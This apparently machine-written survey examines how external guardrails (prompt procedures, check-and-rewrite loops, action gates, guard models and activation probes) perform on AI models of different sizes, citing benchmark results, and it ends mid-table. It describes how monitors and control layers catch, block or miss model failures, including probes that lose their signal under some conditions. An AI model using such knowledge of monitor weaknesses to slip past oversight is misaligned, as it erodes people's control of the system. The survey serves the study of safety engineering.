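# How the effectiveness of external governance layers changes with model size

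## What external governance layers are and how size enters

An external governance layer is any component outside an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that instructs, checks, limits, repairs or blocks what the model does. The governed model is the model whose behaviour the layer is meant to keep within rules. A layer can be as small as one sentence in a prompt or as large as a second neural network that reads every answer before a user sees it. Developers like these layers because adding one doesn't require retraining the model, which they often can't do.

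The other way to get a model to follow rules is to train the rules in. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the usual objection that training makes unsafe actions less likely but cannot guarantee that a model will never take one, because language models are probabilistic. The paper divides "guardrails", the common industry term for such layers, into neural ones, which are learned models, and symbolic ones, which are code that applies explicit rules. It treats symbolic guardrails as the more promising way to get guarantees. Any such guarantee covers only the violations that someone has written down as a rule.

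The separation matters most for agents, meaning models that use tools to do things such as edit files, call other programs or move a robot arm. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system in which the model proposes an action and the host program decides whether to authorise it. The paper claims no formal safety guarantee for this. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to robots and notes that engineers can then test or change the rules without touching the model. A team can also keep the rules and swap the model, so a layer designed around a frontier system (one of the most capable models of its day) can be used with a model that runs on a phone. It is hard to know in advance whether the layer will still help there, since most teams try their layer on only a few models.

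### Kinds of layer

A **written procedure** is a set of rules or steps in the model's prompt that the model must read and follow. A clinic might tell its assistant to look up the insurer's policy before submitting a request and to re-read each record after saving it. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, added a procedure of about 5,200 characters before healthcare tasks and compared it with shorter versions, down to a single sentence telling the agent to re-read every write. Nothing outside the model enforces the procedure, so it works only as far as the model can keep track of it while doing the task.

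In a **check-and-rewrite loop**, a program tests the model's answer and, if it fails, sends it back to the model to revise. For example, if a user asks for a summary of no more than 300 characters and the model writes 340, the program returns the text with the count and the limit. In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) built a loop of this kind for everyday requests about length, number of items, format and forbidden words. Fixed rules extract the requests from the user's message, a separate checker measures the answer against each one, and the model is told which ones it missed. The governed model needs intelligence to rewrite the answer, but it plays no part in the checking.

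A **gate** is code that blocks an action, an output format or a claim of completion unless a test passes. For example, a gate can stop a bank's assistant from sending a transfer until the customer has confirmed the amount. *Soteria* (2026) gives a trace in which a model tries to skip a required step, the "No-Flown" check. The gate blocks the call and returns an error that lists the available actions, and the model corrects itself over the next two steps. *Mingbird* (2026), a system for running small open models on local machines, has a finish gate that rejects a claim of completion when the agent has done no work. The gate also runs the task's own tests if the working folder contains a test file.

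A **guard model** is a separate model that classifies prompts, reasoning or answers as allowed or not. For example, a shop's chatbot drafts a reply, and a second model withholds it if it gives away another customer's address. *guardscope* (2026) lists Llama Guard as an example of a dedicated guard model. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) instead uses a general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It screens the agent's inputs and is also the last check before a response reaches the user.

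A **probe** is a small classifier that reads the governed model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. A chat service could train one on activations from past requests for weapon-making instructions, then use it to flag new requests that produce similar activations. A probe adds little computation because no second model has to run, but it needs access to the model's internals and must be refitted before it works on a different model. *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window* (2026), which monitors similar internal signals, reports that Phi-3-mini gave a usable signal with its chat template switched off and none with it on. It also reports the weakest signals in its largest models, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters. That would matter a good deal if other groups reproduced it, but it comes from a single, rather idiosyncratic framework.

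Real systems combine these categories. Loops and gates usually sit in the harness (or scaffold), the software around a model that assembles its prompt, runs its tools and decides when work is finished. A cascade runs a low-compute check, such as a probe, on all traffic and passes only doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute, such as a guard model. A single component can also fit several categories. The system in *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) intercepts each tool call before it runs and returns one of three verdicts: pass, block or corrective feedback. The agent gets two retries, after which the system blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. This system is a gate with a rewrite loop, and it is also a guard model because a large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes the judgements.

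### What "size" can mean

The obvious measure of a model's size is its total number of parameters, or weights. This became a poor guide to how much compute a model needs to run once developers adopted mixture-of-experts designs, which divide the model into many sub-networks and send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses are called active parameters. The model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, under 4%. The active count also depends on whether it includes the table that turns input tokens into numbers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model of 31.75 billion parameters, with 3.31 billion active excluding the table and 3.75 billion including it.

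A model's size in memory also depends on the number of bits per weight. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, so the same model needs about a quarter of the memory. Size can also be judged by measured capability, which is how well the model does on some set of tasks. This is often the only usable measure for closed frontier models because their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

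Google's open Gemma 4 family shows how much these differ. The parameter counts and scores below are from Google DeepMind's model card, and the approximate memory figures are from Google's documentation. Tau2 is a benchmark of tool-using agents that must follow a policy.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Memory, 16-bit | Memory, 4-bit | Tau2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5.1B | 2.3B | 11.4 GB | 2.9 GB | 24.5% |
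| E4B | 8B | 4.5B | 17.9 GB | 4.5 GB | 42.2% |
| 12B | 11.95B | 11.95B | 26.7 GB | 6.7 GB | 69.0% |
| 26B A4B | 25.2B | 3.8B | 57.7 GB | 14.4 GB | 68.2% |
| 31B | 30.7B | 30.7B | 69.9 GB | 17.5 GB | 76.9% |

(For the two smallest models, "used per token" is what Google calls effective parameters. It leaves out large embedding tables that the model only looks things up in.)

The 26B A4B model runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, needs the memory of a 26-billion one because every expert has to sit in memory, and on Tau2 scores about the same as the 12B. Someone who sorted these models by active parameters would put it next to E4B, which it beats by 26 points. Bits reorder things again: the 31B model at 4 bits takes slightly less memory than E4B at 16. (The memory figures cover loading the model and leave out the extra that a long conversation needs.)

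Capability also depends on a model's age. Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation, scores 20.8% on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, against 37.5% for Gemma 4 E2B, which has less than a tenth of its effective parameters. Google DeepMind ran the older model without its successor's step-by-step "thinking" mode, so some of that gap comes from the mode rather than the weights. On MMLU Pro, a test heavy on knowledge, the older model scores higher, 67.6% to 60.0%. Size is therefore a poor guide to capability, which also varies by task. Total parameters and bits per parameter determine whether a model fits on a device, and active parameters largely determine how fast it runs. How often the model breaks a rule, and whether it can fix its answer on request, depend on its capability at the given task.

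All of this describes the governed model. The layer has a size of its own, and the two vary independently. A gate may be ten lines of code around a trillion-parameter model, while a 2-billion-parameter assistant may sit behind a guard model fifteen times larger. A finding that "guardrails work better on bigger models" means little until one knows which of the two got bigger. Naik and colleagues kept the guard fixed and changed only the governed model, across six of them. The improvement in overall score ran from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the weaker models in the set. That is evidence about governed models. It can't show what a smaller or larger guard would have done. (It also needs some caution, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the test scenarios and judged the runs as well as powering the guardrails, although its judgements matched human ones in 56 of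 60 sampled cases.)

### Counting what a layer fixes and what it spoils

Suppose the governed model, left alone, fails on a share *p* of cases. This is the headroom, and it is the most a layer could ever fix. The layer catches a share *c* of the failures and fixes a share *s* of those it catches. It also misfires: it intervenes on a share *f* of the outputs that were good already, and spoils a share *b* of those. Then

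**net gain = p·c·s − (1 − p)·f·b**

The first term is the share of all cases that go from bad to good, and the second is the share that go from good to bad. In an invented example, the layer catches 80% of failures (*c* = 0.8), wrongly intervenes on 5% of good outputs (*f* = 0.05) and spoils half of those (*b* = 0.5).

| Invented case | p | s | Fixed | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
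| Middling model | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.192 | 0.015 | +0.177 |
| Strong model | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.025 | −0.015 |
| Very weak model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.001 | +0.037 |

The layer is the same for the middling and the strong model, but the strong model fails so seldom that false alarms outnumber real catches by about three to one and do more damage than the catches repair. With these rates, the layer's benefit and harm balance when the model fails on about 5% of cases, and the layer does net harm when the model fails less often than that.

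The very weak model, by contrast, has many failures to fix, and the layer catches most of them, but the model can repair few of them. If it could repair 60% of caught failures, as the other two do, the gain would be about +0.455 instead of +0.037. So a layer that leaves the repair to the governed model can help most when the model is of middling strength, because such a model still has plenty of failures and is able to fix them. Whether real layers behave this way depends on the rates, which may differ between models. For example, a strong model's few remaining failures may well be the hardest to catch.

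Several groups have arrived at the same accounting in different notation. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses a version of it for repeated rounds of self-correction. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, combines catching and fixing into one correction rate, and misfiring and spoiling into one corruption rate, then works out how the ratio between them needed for the layer to help rises with the model's success rate. For a model that succeeds 75% of the time, the correction rate has to be more than 3 times the corruption rate. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times. Since the correction rate can't exceed 100%, a layer that spoils more than about one in nineteen of the 95% model's good outputs lowers its success rate, even if it fixes every bad one.

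The groups' agreement is expected, because the formula holds for any set of cases with outcomes recorded before and after. It is unclear whether rates measured in one setting hold in another, and Reitich's own data show that they can differ greatly. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 received worked solutions from Mistral, another open model. These solutions corrected 32 of Llama's 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Llama's solutions corrected 263 of Mistral's 327 wrong answers and corrupted only 10 of its 173 right ones. The correction and corruption rates both differed between the two directions, as did the headroom.

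The best real test of the formula is in chemistry. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) had a program look up each molecular formula that a model stated and give the model the correct value whenever it found a mismatch. The models' error rate before the check was 22%, the program caught 82% of errors, and the models repaired 97% of those caught. From these rates, the formula predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%. As expected, models with more headroom improved more. Qwen3-235B went from 46% errors to 1%, while GPT-5.5 went from 1% to 0%, a change too small to be significant.

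Headroom alone did not guarantee a gain. The same Qwen model got 59% of its formation energies (the energy of forming a compound from its elements) wrong, but the check brought no significant improvement because the program caught none of the 57 errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half its molecular formulas wrong, and the check did not help because the program could not read the Unicode subscripts the model used. The models fixed 80% to 97% of flagged errors in every category, since the program supplied the right answer and they only had to insert it. When a different detector flagged errors without supplying a value, only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct. The repair share *s* therefore depends partly on the layer, and a weak model has less to do when the layer does more of the repair.

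Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied models that revise their own answers with no outside check, using their own confidence to choose which answers to revise. At 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, the models had many errors to fix, but their confidence was too poor a signal of which answers were wrong. From 4 to 12 billion, the signal was better, but there was hardly anything left to gain. The pattern matches the invented example, except that the small models here fail at catching errors rather than repairing them. An external checker could in principle catch those errors.

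The accounting also depends on what counts as a failure, and Yuan's loop shows a clear gain on a 14-billion-parameter model by one measure and a heavy loss by another. With the loop, the model met every request the rules had detected in 281 of 329 answers, up from 215. Yuan also checked whether the answers were usable at all on 60 prompts where the loop had stepped in. One annotator found 49 of the original answers usable, and judged that the rewrite had spoiled 33 of those and rescued 2 of the other 11. A second, stricter annotator found 32 usable, and judged that the rewrite had spoiled 20 of those and rescued none of the others. Both annotators were AI models, and a sample of answers that needed repair is weak evidence about answers in general.

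### Blocking and repairing

A layer that blocks a harmful action prevents the harm but leaves the task undone, so safety and usefulness need separate scores. In the earlier example of an invented middling model, if all failures are unsafe actions and the layer only blocks actions, with no second attempt, unsafe outcomes drop from 40% of cases to 8%. Completed tasks also drop, from 60% to 57%, because the layer wrongly stops 5% of the tasks that would have succeeded and repairs none of the failures.

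As *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) recounts, Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce exactly the safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2005 that a monitor that can also suppress and insert actions enforces strictly more. Finishing a task is not a safety property, and stopping the program early does not help achieve it.

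*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites results in which enforcement intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. *SiLR* (2026) summarizes this as "enforcement is not recovery" and raises a harder problem. If a power grid, for example, is already in an unsafe state, every available next step may leave it unsafe for a while, so a gate that rejects all unsafe steps will also reject the steps needed for recovery.

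Qin and colleagues measured interception and recovery separately in 1,000 simulated robot trials. Their layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions and recovered from 90.7% of the problems that arose during a run. It was no better at interception than the rule-checking systems they compared it with. It did better only on measures of what happened after an action had started, so reporting interception alone would have missed the difference.

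Model size matters here because it affects how well the model recovers after a gate blocks an action. A gate that tests for a given forbidden action stops it whichever model proposed it. In most designs, the governed model then reads an error message and has to find another way, which tests its capability. A gate's safety score might therefore carry over from a large model to a small one much better than its usefulness score does. Recovery is hard even for a strong model. Naik and colleagues found that, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, corrective feedback turned 30 of 151 failed runs into successes but caused 2 of the 429 runs that had passed to fail.

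Blocking an agent's actions can make it more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents whose forbidden actions silently corrupted the records they were working on, after which no later step could make the task succeed. Blocking those actions kept the records intact, and both safety and the task completion rate rose.

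## Written procedures and the model's spare capacity

A language model generates each token from the text already in its context, weighted by a mechanism called attention. A written procedure adds to that text, so the model has more to process at every step. The procedure usually fits easily in the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. A procedure of 5,200 characters is roughly 1,300 tokens, under 1% of a 200,000-token window. Applying it is harder, because the model may have to identify, thirty steps into a task, that a rule from the top of the prompt now applies, and follow it without losing track of the work.

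Johnson and Naimi use "spare capacity" for the ability a model has left over while it does a task. They propose that a written procedure helps a model with plenty of spare capacity, but otherwise takes up capacity the model needs for the task itself. If they are right, the small models that fail most are also the least able to use a procedure that would prevent those failures.

### The same procedure on different models

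The test used CHI-Bench, a simulation of healthcare administration with 20 applications, 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. It has 75 tasks, 25 in each of three domains. In prior-authorization, a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In utilization-management, the insurer decides on such a request. In care-management, staff contact patients and plan their care. Each task gets a score from 0 to 1 based on weighted checks of the final records, and it counts as a pass only if those records satisfy every required check. The written procedure set out a working cycle, a set of skills and nine kinds of decision that an agent must not make alone. Each model attempted the same tasks with and without the procedure, usually once per condition, and only the prompt changed.

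Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed the clearest gain. Its pass rate rose from 24% to 40% on prior-authorization and from 8% to 16% on utilization-management. With 25 tasks per domain, these gains amount to four and two more passes, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily (12–43% against 23–59% on prior-authorization). A second pair of runs had different pass rates but the same 16-point gain.

For other models, the change in average score was as follows.

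| Model | Prior-authorization | Utilization-management | Care-management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (4B effective) | +0.005 | 0.000 | – |
| Nemotron-3 nano (3B active) | +0.030 | 0.000 | – |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | −0.114 | +0.077 | – |
| gpt-oss (120B) | +0.028 | −0.034 | – |
| Kimi 2.7-code | +0.056 | −0.021 | −0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.056 | −0.248 | – |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +0.014 | +0.006 | +0.007 |

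The two smallest models scored between 0.04 and 0.15 without the procedure, and adding it hardly changed their scores. For gpt-oss-120B, the average over 73 tasks in all three domains rose from 0.330 to 0.333.

Johnson and Naimi sort the results into three capability regimes. In the lowest, the model can barely do the task and the procedure changes nothing. In the middle, the model can do the task but has little spare capacity, and the procedure's effect is about zero on average and occasionally disastrous. At the frontier, the procedure improves results for some models in some domains. These regimes apply only to models that can call tools and finish their work. A medically trained 27-billion-parameter model could not call tools, and a 158-billion-parameter model could not finish its work. They add that active parameters matter more than total parameters, since a trillion-parameter Kimi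 model with about 32 billion active parameters behaved like a model with little spare capacity.

In the frontier regime, written procedures helped in about half the cases in this table. On prior-authorization, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each rose from 12% to 32% of tasks passed, gaining five tasks and losing none. On utilization-management, the same text made Gemini do worse on 13 tasks and better on 5. GPT-5.6-sol's results barely changed anywhere.

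### Shorter text, and more specific text

On the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, Johnson and Naimi compared four versions of the prompt over 20 tasks.

| Added to the prompt | Prior-authorization | Utilization-management | All 20 tasks | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.270 | 0.672 | 0.431 | 2 |
| Full procedure (about 5,200 characters) | 0.156 | 0.750 | 0.393 | 1 |
| Shortened procedure (about 1,200 characters) | 0.289 | 0.761 | 0.478 | 2 |
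| One sentence: re-read every write to confirm it was saved | 0.403 | 0.870 | 0.590 | 4 |

The single sentence did best in both domains. It addressed the most common failure among the open models, which was to make a change and move on without checking that the system had saved it. Johnson and Naimi conclude that the length of the full procedure caused the loss, since a condensed version with the same ideas recovered it.

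The numbers are thinner than they look. The combined averages fit a split of 12 prior-authorization and 8 utilization-management tasks. One prior-authorization task fell from 1.00 to 0.10 under the full procedure, which would account for about two-thirds of the loss in that domain. Without that task, the full procedure would have come out very slightly ahead of no procedure at all. The single sentence's lead is larger, but a sign test, which counts how many tasks went up and how many went down, gives a p-value of about 0.75, so chance could easily produce a split like this one. The comparison also can't separate length from content. That would take a version with 5,200 characters of harmless filler, or the useful sentence buried inside the long procedure. (One sentence is no guarantee either: a similar instruction did nothing for a 2-billion-parameter model in a separate study of hard limits.)

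For the frontier model, a "definition of done" for each case mattered more. The general procedure treats every case alike, so Johnson and Naimi specified what the finished work in each case must contain, using the case's own policy and records and published standards, never the answer key. Many of the remaining errors concerned billing and diagnosis codes, where the benchmark's answer was the code the clinic had recorded but the model tended to choose the textbook one. With this specification and some general advice on decisions added to the procedure, Opus 4.8 passed 17 of 25 prior-authorization tasks (68%, 95% interval 48–83%) with one attempt at each. Selecting among five attempts gave 84%, but that is a different measure and is not comparable with the 24% and 40% above.

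Johnson and Naimi refined these specifications while looking at which of the same 25 tasks had failed, so some of the gain may come from overfitting to those tasks. To check, they froze everything and removed the case-specific facts, leaving the procedure and the general advice. Opus then passed 12 tasks, or 48%. They take this as evidence that the procedure and general advice carry over to new cases, because the lower end of the interval for this result (30%) is above the 24% baseline. But the baseline's own interval reaches 43%, so the two overlap, and the frozen test still used the old tasks. When the facts were added back, Opus passed seven more tasks but failed two that it had passed without them.

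The specification also had mixed results elsewhere. In utilization management, it raised the single-attempt pass rate to 39%, compared with 16% for the general procedure. In care management, its rate was 40%, compared with 56% for the general procedure, though the two runs used different simulated patients.

Adding the definition of done to the general procedure lengthens the prompt, yet the results still improve, at least on prior authorization and utilization management. The definition also does part of the model's work, much as the chemistry check in the previous section did by supplying the correct formula. A small model might benefit from that even more than a large one, but Johnson and Naimi report the definition's effect only for frontier models.

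### Testing the explanation

Johnson and Naimi infer spare capacity from the outcomes rather than measuring it, and they call it a hypothesis, "supported, not established as causal". The explanation risks being circular, because a model is said to have spare capacity if the procedure helps it, and the procedure is said to help because the model has spare capacity. Avoiding this requires a separate indicator of capacity, and the obvious candidate is how well the model does unaided.

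A model's pass rate without a procedure poorly predicts how much the procedure will help. On prior-authorization, Opus 4.8 and Kimi 2.6 both passed 24% of tasks without a procedure, but with one, Opus rose to 40% and Kimi 2.6 fell to 16%. GPT-5.6-sol stayed at 28%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each started at 12% and gained 20 points. Pass rate is not the same as capacity, and a shift of two tasks in 25 means little. These caveats weaken the evidence against the spare-capacity hypothesis, but the frontier results still give it little support.

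Some of the frontier failures came partly from the wording of the written procedure, which extra model capacity would not have fixed. In certain tasks, a software tool recommends submitting a request that the model should hold back. One frontier model overrode the tool every time, and another obeyed it every time, even with maximum reasoning effort and explicit permission to override. Johnson and Naimi traced part of this to their own procedure, in which they had instructed the agent to drive each case to its correct final status. When they rewrote that paragraph so that denying, escalating and asking for more information also counted as complete outcomes, the score on the task with the most persistent failures rose from 0 to 1.

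An experiment on gpt-oss-120B came closest to manipulating spare capacity directly, by varying the procedure and the amount of reasoning separately. If a lack of capacity is the problem, more reasoning should help the model use the procedure. On prior-authorization, the procedure and the extra reasoning each added about 0.05, and together they added 0.099, about the sum of the separate gains. On care-management, the combination scored below the baseline, and the number of tasks the agent finished dropped from three or four out of 25 to none.

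One gain from a small sample in this study did not replicate on other models. The procedure raised Opus 4.8's passes from two to four on six care-management tasks. But when Johnson and Naimi ran the full domain on two other models, GPT-5.6-sol's passes fell from six to two over 24 tasks, and Kimi 2.7-code's average score fell by 0.188. They had no valid full-domain baseline for Opus in the same set-up, so they could not test whether its gain held over more tasks. Most comparisons in the study rest on 5 to 25 tasks, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect.

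### Following many rules at once

Larger experiments have tested a simpler question, how many rules a model can follow at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 requirements, all of which a program could check. On average, the models met a lone requirement about 71% of the time. In Vasileva's fitted curve, each added requirement reduces the chance of meeting any given one to about 92% of its previous value. Failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all the requirements is close to the product of the separate chances. A modest difference between two models on single rules therefore becomes a large one on a whole procedure. For example, a model that follows each of ten independent rules 95% of the time follows all ten about 60% of the time, while a model that follows each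 rule 90% of the time follows all ten about 35% of the time.

GPT-5.5 met every requirement more than half the time when given up to six, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so with up to five. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half by the time they had three requirements. Size made little difference within the Llama 3.1 family. The 405B version met 46.4% of individual requirements and the 70B version met 44.6%, and they met all requirements in 12.4% and 11.6% of tasks, respectively. GPT-5.5 reached 64.2%.

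In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested up to 160 rules for a short essay, most of them about words to include or avoid. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule, with 160 essays per cell.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
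| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

The two smaller open models trail at every point up to 40 rules, but Eliav ran them with reasoning turned off, so size is not the only difference. By 80 rules, perfect compliance is too low in every model for a useful comparison. For a developer who needs perfect compliance with a long rulebook, a frontier model is therefore little better than a small one.

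Perfect compliance is a harsh measure, since one wrong word under 80 rules counts as failure. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured how many rules a model can hold while applying them correctly 95% of the time. Each rule replaced one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini held about 37 or 38 rules, but only 18 or 19 when the text was dense with words to replace. The number of rules is therefore an incomplete measure of load, because a rule that applies in every sentence adds more load than one that applies once. Kutomanov's review of earlier work also describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models had to keep track of changing values. The models' success depended on their size and not on context window length, which is consistent with the idea that the ability to track information is more limited than the space in the context window.

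Real procedures are harder than these lists in some ways. The agent instructions collected in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words, about twice the length of Johnson and Naimi's procedure, and about 12 constraints. Rules written for real use can also conflict. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that growing conflict between instructions is an important reason performance falls as instructions are added. Shortening a procedure may therefore help partly because it removes contradictions, which is unrelated to the model's capacity.

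### What rules cost the task itself

All of that concerns whether models follow the rules. The spare-capacity idea makes a further claim, that following them takes something away from the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested this neatly. They took problems a model had already solved, described five features of its own correct answer, such as length or method, and added those as requirements. The model had already shown that it could meet them. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of problems still solved rose with size:

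| Parameters | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still solved | 64.1% | 65.4% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 78.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 91.4%. This is the best independent support for the idea that rules reduce smaller models' performance more, but the trend does not hold in programming, where the 14B model kept 42.8% and the 1.5B model 61.6%. Each model was also tested only on problems it could solve, so the larger models were probably working on harder ones. Part of the loss also has little to do with rules. Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with requirements, without adding any requirements. Across six models, about 5% of the solved problems were lost after this rewording alone. Qi and colleagues call that loss negligible, but it is about half of the 11% or so lost with the requirements.

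They also found that the model attended more to the text of the requirements in failed answers than in successful ones, especially near the end. This is consistent with rules taking up capacity the model needs for the task, although the model might also return to the requirements after it has already gone wrong.

Other tests of competition between tasks are less favourable. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, added a small side task to a fixed problem, with 200 problems per condition. When the side task was arithmetic, Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost 9.5, 3.5 and 1 points on following a chain of facts, so the loss shrank as size increased. On mathematical word problems they lost 9, 5 and 9 points, and on analogies they lost 10.5, gained 1 and lost 9. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*,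 had two models count identical items while carrying a second task. For each model, only one of the three second tasks lowered the count more than extra text did, and for one model that difference was uncertain. They conclude that their evidence does not show a shared resource.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports a more dramatic drop, from 93% to 27%, in the arithmetic accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini when it also had to follow a formatting rule. The 93% is for single problems and the 27% is for chains of three, so the harder task must explain some of the drop.

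### When weaker models gain more

In contrast to Johnson and Naimi's results, several experiments found larger gains for weaker models. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), detailed prompts written by GPT-4o improved Llama 3.1 8B by 7.88%, the 70B version by 5.33% and the 405B version by 3.95%. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a harness built by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 0.262 and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 0.110. That harness included ordinary code as well as instructions, so it did some of the models' work.

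The results probably disagree partly because the kinds of text differ. A prompt that explains how to solve a problem replaces thinking the small model would have done badly, while a governance procedure mostly adds duties, such as logging, checking and escalating, to a task that stays as hard as before. The benchmarks also differ, since a model has far less to keep track of in a short reasoning question than in a healthcare case worked through 87 tools.

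*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering both kinds. It tested "skills", folders of written procedure that often include scripts and templates, on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. All 18 improved, by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained least, going from 16.0% to 20.1%. GLM 5.1, which started in the middle at 32.7%, gained most, at 25.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 started at 45.7% and gained 8.4. This pattern roughly resembles the invented example in the previous section, where the middling model gained most, but there are exceptions. MiniMax M2.7 started at 18.1%, barely above Flash Lite, and gained 16.8 points, while GPT-5.5 had the highest starting point and gained 15.8.

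Compact skills brought a gain of 19.0 points, standard-length skills 21.5, and exhaustive documentation only 0.7. Each task came with its own skills, so differences between tasks may account for some of the difference, but the direction matches the results for the four prompts on the 35B model. The harness also mattered. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source one. That gap is bigger than many of the differences between models, so a developer who moves a procedure to a smaller model and a new harness at once won't know which of the two changed its effect.

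## Checking an answer and asking for a rewrite

A check-and-rewrite loop uses ordinary code to keep track of the rules and check whether an answer follows them, whereas a written procedure leaves both tasks to the model. The loop should suit small models, since they often miscount characters and code counts them reliably. Yuan's *Logical AI OS* tests the idea on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

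Fixed rules extract the user's requests, and a separate checker tests the answer against each one. While the model writes, the loop can also count characters and items and control when the model may stop. If the answer doesn't meet a request, the loop tries to repair the answer or returns the original.

Yuan tried three versions of the last step. Whole-answer retry sends the model the failed requests with their target values and asks for one complete rewrite. A local patch changes only the failing part, if the loop can locate it. The conservative strategy tries mechanical fixes and then a local patch, and delivers the result only if every request passes. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

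### Two measures of the gain

The test used 329 Chinese prompts, 120 of them synthetic and 209 from a public benchmark. The four models were three ordinary Qwen2.5 models and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model built on a Qwen base, all run at 4-bit precision. An answer counts as compliant if it meets every request the rules extracted from the prompt. The rules found no requests in 25 prompts, so every model's answers to those prompts count as compliant. After fixing a mismatch in how the loop and the checker counted length, Yuan reran the loop with whole-answer retry. The last two columns below are calculated from the compliance counts.

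| Model | Compliant without loop | Compliant with loop | Answers gained | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 167 | 259 | 92 | 57% |
| 7B | 209 | 284 | 75 | 63% |
| 14B | 215 | 281 | 66 | 58% |
| 7B reasoning | 170 | 238 | 68 | 43% |

Chance can't explain any of these gains, and no compliant answer became noncompliant. The number of repaired answers falls from 92 to 75 to 66 as the ordinary models get larger, because the larger models have fewer failures to repair. The loop repairs failures about equally well at all three sizes. The share it repairs shows no trend, given an uncertainty of roughly 8 or 9 percentage points either way at each size.

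A developer deciding whether to add the loop to a given model needs the absolute gain, which is the number of extra users who get what they asked for. Someone predicting the effect on an untested model needs both the share of failures repaired and that model's failure rate. A model that failed on 5% of these prompts, about 16 of them, would gain only about 9 answers if the loop repaired 58% of its failures, and nobody has checked that the share stays at 58% for such a model.

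The fall in absolute gain is the more robust of the two results. Before the rerun, Yuan scored one set of answers with an original checker and then with a corrected one, and the absolute gain fell with size both times. The shares were 52%, 57% and 47% with the original checker and 41%, 45% and 46% with the corrected one, so the ranking of the models by share depends on the checker. The share also depends on training. The reasoning model's share was 20 points below that of the ordinary model of the same size, a bigger gap than any between the 3B, 7B and 14B models.

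On the two 7-billion-parameter models, Yuan replaced the message naming the failed requirement with a general request to answer again and meet all the requirements. The ordinary model gained 2 compliant answers and the reasoning model gained 6, but neither gain was distinguishable from chance. Under the same checker, the original loop had added 54 and 47. This doesn't show that naming the failed requirement made the difference, because the loop also controlled length during generation and the "try again" version did not.

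### What rewriting spoils

Yuan's results for the 14B model, discussed earlier, showed that a compliant answer can still be a bad one. The table adds the 3B model and the other two strategies. Each row covers 60 answers that had triggered a repair, judged by Claude or GPT. The percentages are the share of usable originals that each strategy made unusable.

| Model and annotator | Usable originals | Whole-answer retry | Local patch | Conservative |
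|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Claude | 42 | 52% | 45% | 21% |
| 14B, Claude | 49 | 67% | 53% | 24% |
| 3B, GPT | 23 | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| 14B, GPT | 32 | 63% | 41% | 28% |

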